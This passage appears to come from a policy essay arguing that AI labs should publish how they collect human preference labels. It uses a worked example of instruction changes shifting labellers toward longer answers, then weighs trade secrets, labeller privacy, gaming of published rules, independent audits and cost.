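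| Dates and people | 2 March to 10 April; 60 labellers (L01–L60) and 3 facilitators (F1–F3) |
| Question and answers | "Which response is better?" A, B or tie; ties left out of training |
| Screen | Responses side by side in random order; screenshots attached |
| Instructions | Version 1 (2 March): "Choose the response that answers the question best." Version 2 (23 March) adds: "Good answers explain why each step matters." |
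| Worked examples | Version 1: four pairs, and the longer response wins two. Version 2: four new pairs, and the longer response wins all four |
| Facilitation | Chat log attached; 20-minute call on 23 March, script attached |
| Responses | From the lab's older model until 27 March, then from its newer model |
| Exclusions | Sessions that match fewer than 80% of the gold labels; new gold labels from 23 March |
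| Protocol tests | None |

The lab also publishes the labels, which a reader can group by date:

| Weeks | Instructions | Model | Labels kept | Ties | Longer response preferred (without ties) | Labels excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Version 1 | Older | 6,000 | 20% | 52% | 50 |
| 4 | Version 2 | Older | 2,000 | 12% | 60% | 200 |
| 5–6 | Version 2 | Newer | 4,000 | 12% | 66% | 400 |

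Labellers preferred the longer response 58% of the time overall, and the dates suggest that the change in instructions contributed to this. The preference was weak for three weeks, then rose by 8 points in the week the instructions changed, while the same model was still writing the responses. The later rise to 66% is harder to interpret, because the newer model's long answers may have been better. Someone who had only the finished dataset would not see these changes, and might conclude that people like long answers to cooking questions.

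The exclusions account for part of the 8 points. In week 4 the lab discarded 200 labels from sessions that failed the new quality check, and 140 of them favoured the shorter response. Putting them back lowers the week's figure from 60% to 57%. About 3 of the 8 points therefore came from discarding labels that disagreed with the new standard, and the other 5 from labellers choosing differently. (The 50 labels excluded in the first three weeks are too few to matter.)

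Readers can use the labeller codes to see how widespread the change was. Suppose 41 of the 60 labellers chose the longer response more often in week 4 than before, counting the excluded labels. With no real change we would expect about 30, and 41 or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So a few labellers who especially like long answers can't explain the shift. Ties also fell, from 20% to 12%, so some labellers who had seen no difference between two responses may have started choosing the longer one.

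Readers can't tell from the record which part of the new guidance had this effect, because the lab changed its written instructions, examples and gold labels on the same day and also held a call. Even the timing could be a coincidence if the prompts in week 4 happened to suit long answers. Readers can see from the entry "None" under protocol tests that nobody has ruled this out with a randomised comparison. But a team that wants short recipes, for example, could still train only on the version 1 labels, because the lab published the labels with version numbers.

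### Trade secrets

Companies mainly object that this information is valuable to competitors. Anthropic says it withholds details of its human-generated data because they are proprietary. The European Commission accepts a version of this argument, and designed its form to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

A lab can reasonably object to publishing its full guidelines. It may have paid doctors or lawyers to spend months writing them for their fields, and a competitor could copy the result in an afternoon. But the order of the responses, the treatment of ties, the number of exclusions and the dates of changes would help a competitor very little, so the lab could publish those now.

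Nvidia published its guidelines and still had the top reward model on RewardBench in October 2024. But Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it has less to lose by publishing them than a company that sells access to an assistant.

A lab could also publish its instructions after a delay, for example when it retires the model. To show that it hasn't edited them in the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each version on the day that version takes effect. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. The code reveals almost nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters a single word.

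Lambert notes that data vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from open-sourcing the data they buy. A lab that wants to publish its labels should negotiate permission before collection starts.

### Labellers' privacy

Replacing names with codes doesn't make people anonymous. A colleague may recognise a labeller from their working hours, language and written explanations, and a code like F2 hardly hides someone's identity in a project with three facilitators. The labels can also be sensitive, because someone who compares hundreds of answers about abortion or immigration may reveal their own politics.

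Labs can reduce the risk and keep most of the value. They can give the week instead of the exact time, leave out written explanations, and give each labeller a new code in each dataset so that nobody can track a person across projects. For sensitive topics, they could publish only totals for each version of the instructions. They should also tell labellers what they plan to publish before the work begins, because people can't meaningfully agree to it afterwards.

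The codes could also hurt labellers at work. The vendor knows who L17 is, and might stop offering that person work if a published analysis shows that L17 often disagrees with the majority. A lab could forbid this in its contract with the vendor, but the ban would be hard to enforce.

### Gaming the published rules

Some parts of a protocol work only if they are secret. Labellers who know the gold labels can pass the quality check without learning the standard. Detailed rules about dangerous requests could help people find requests the rules don't cover. Labs should therefore withhold current gold labels and some safety cases, and say that they have. Most guidance, such as how to weigh accuracy against tone, is less open to abuse.

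Labs could also release a deliberately misleading record. A lab might publish careful, neutral instructions while its facilitators tell labellers on calls what it really wants. Nobody could detect this from the published documents.

A lab could give an outside auditor the full record of its feedback collection under a confidentiality agreement, including the gold labels, chat logs and exact times. The auditor could check that the published instructions match those on the labellers' screens, and ask a random sample of labellers what their facilitators told them. The auditor should then publish specific findings, such as "the share preferring longer responses rose by 5 points after the instructions changed", because readers would learn much less from a statement that the lab followed good practice.

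Confidential disclosure prevents outside researchers from repeating the analysis, and an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In the EU, a lab could attach its record of how it collected feedback to the technical documentation it already prepares for regulators, who don't depend on the lab for income.

### Cost

Keeping the record takes little extra work if the lab plans for it. The software already has to track which screen to show and where each response goes, so it can store that information with each label. Reconstructing it a year later from old emails and a vendor's memory could be difficult or impossible.

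Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. If preparing the record for publication took $20,000 of staff time, it would add 4% to the cost. Labels for the five-arm randomised experiment would add another $75,000, or 15%. A small team may reasonably decide against the experiment and write "none" in the last row.
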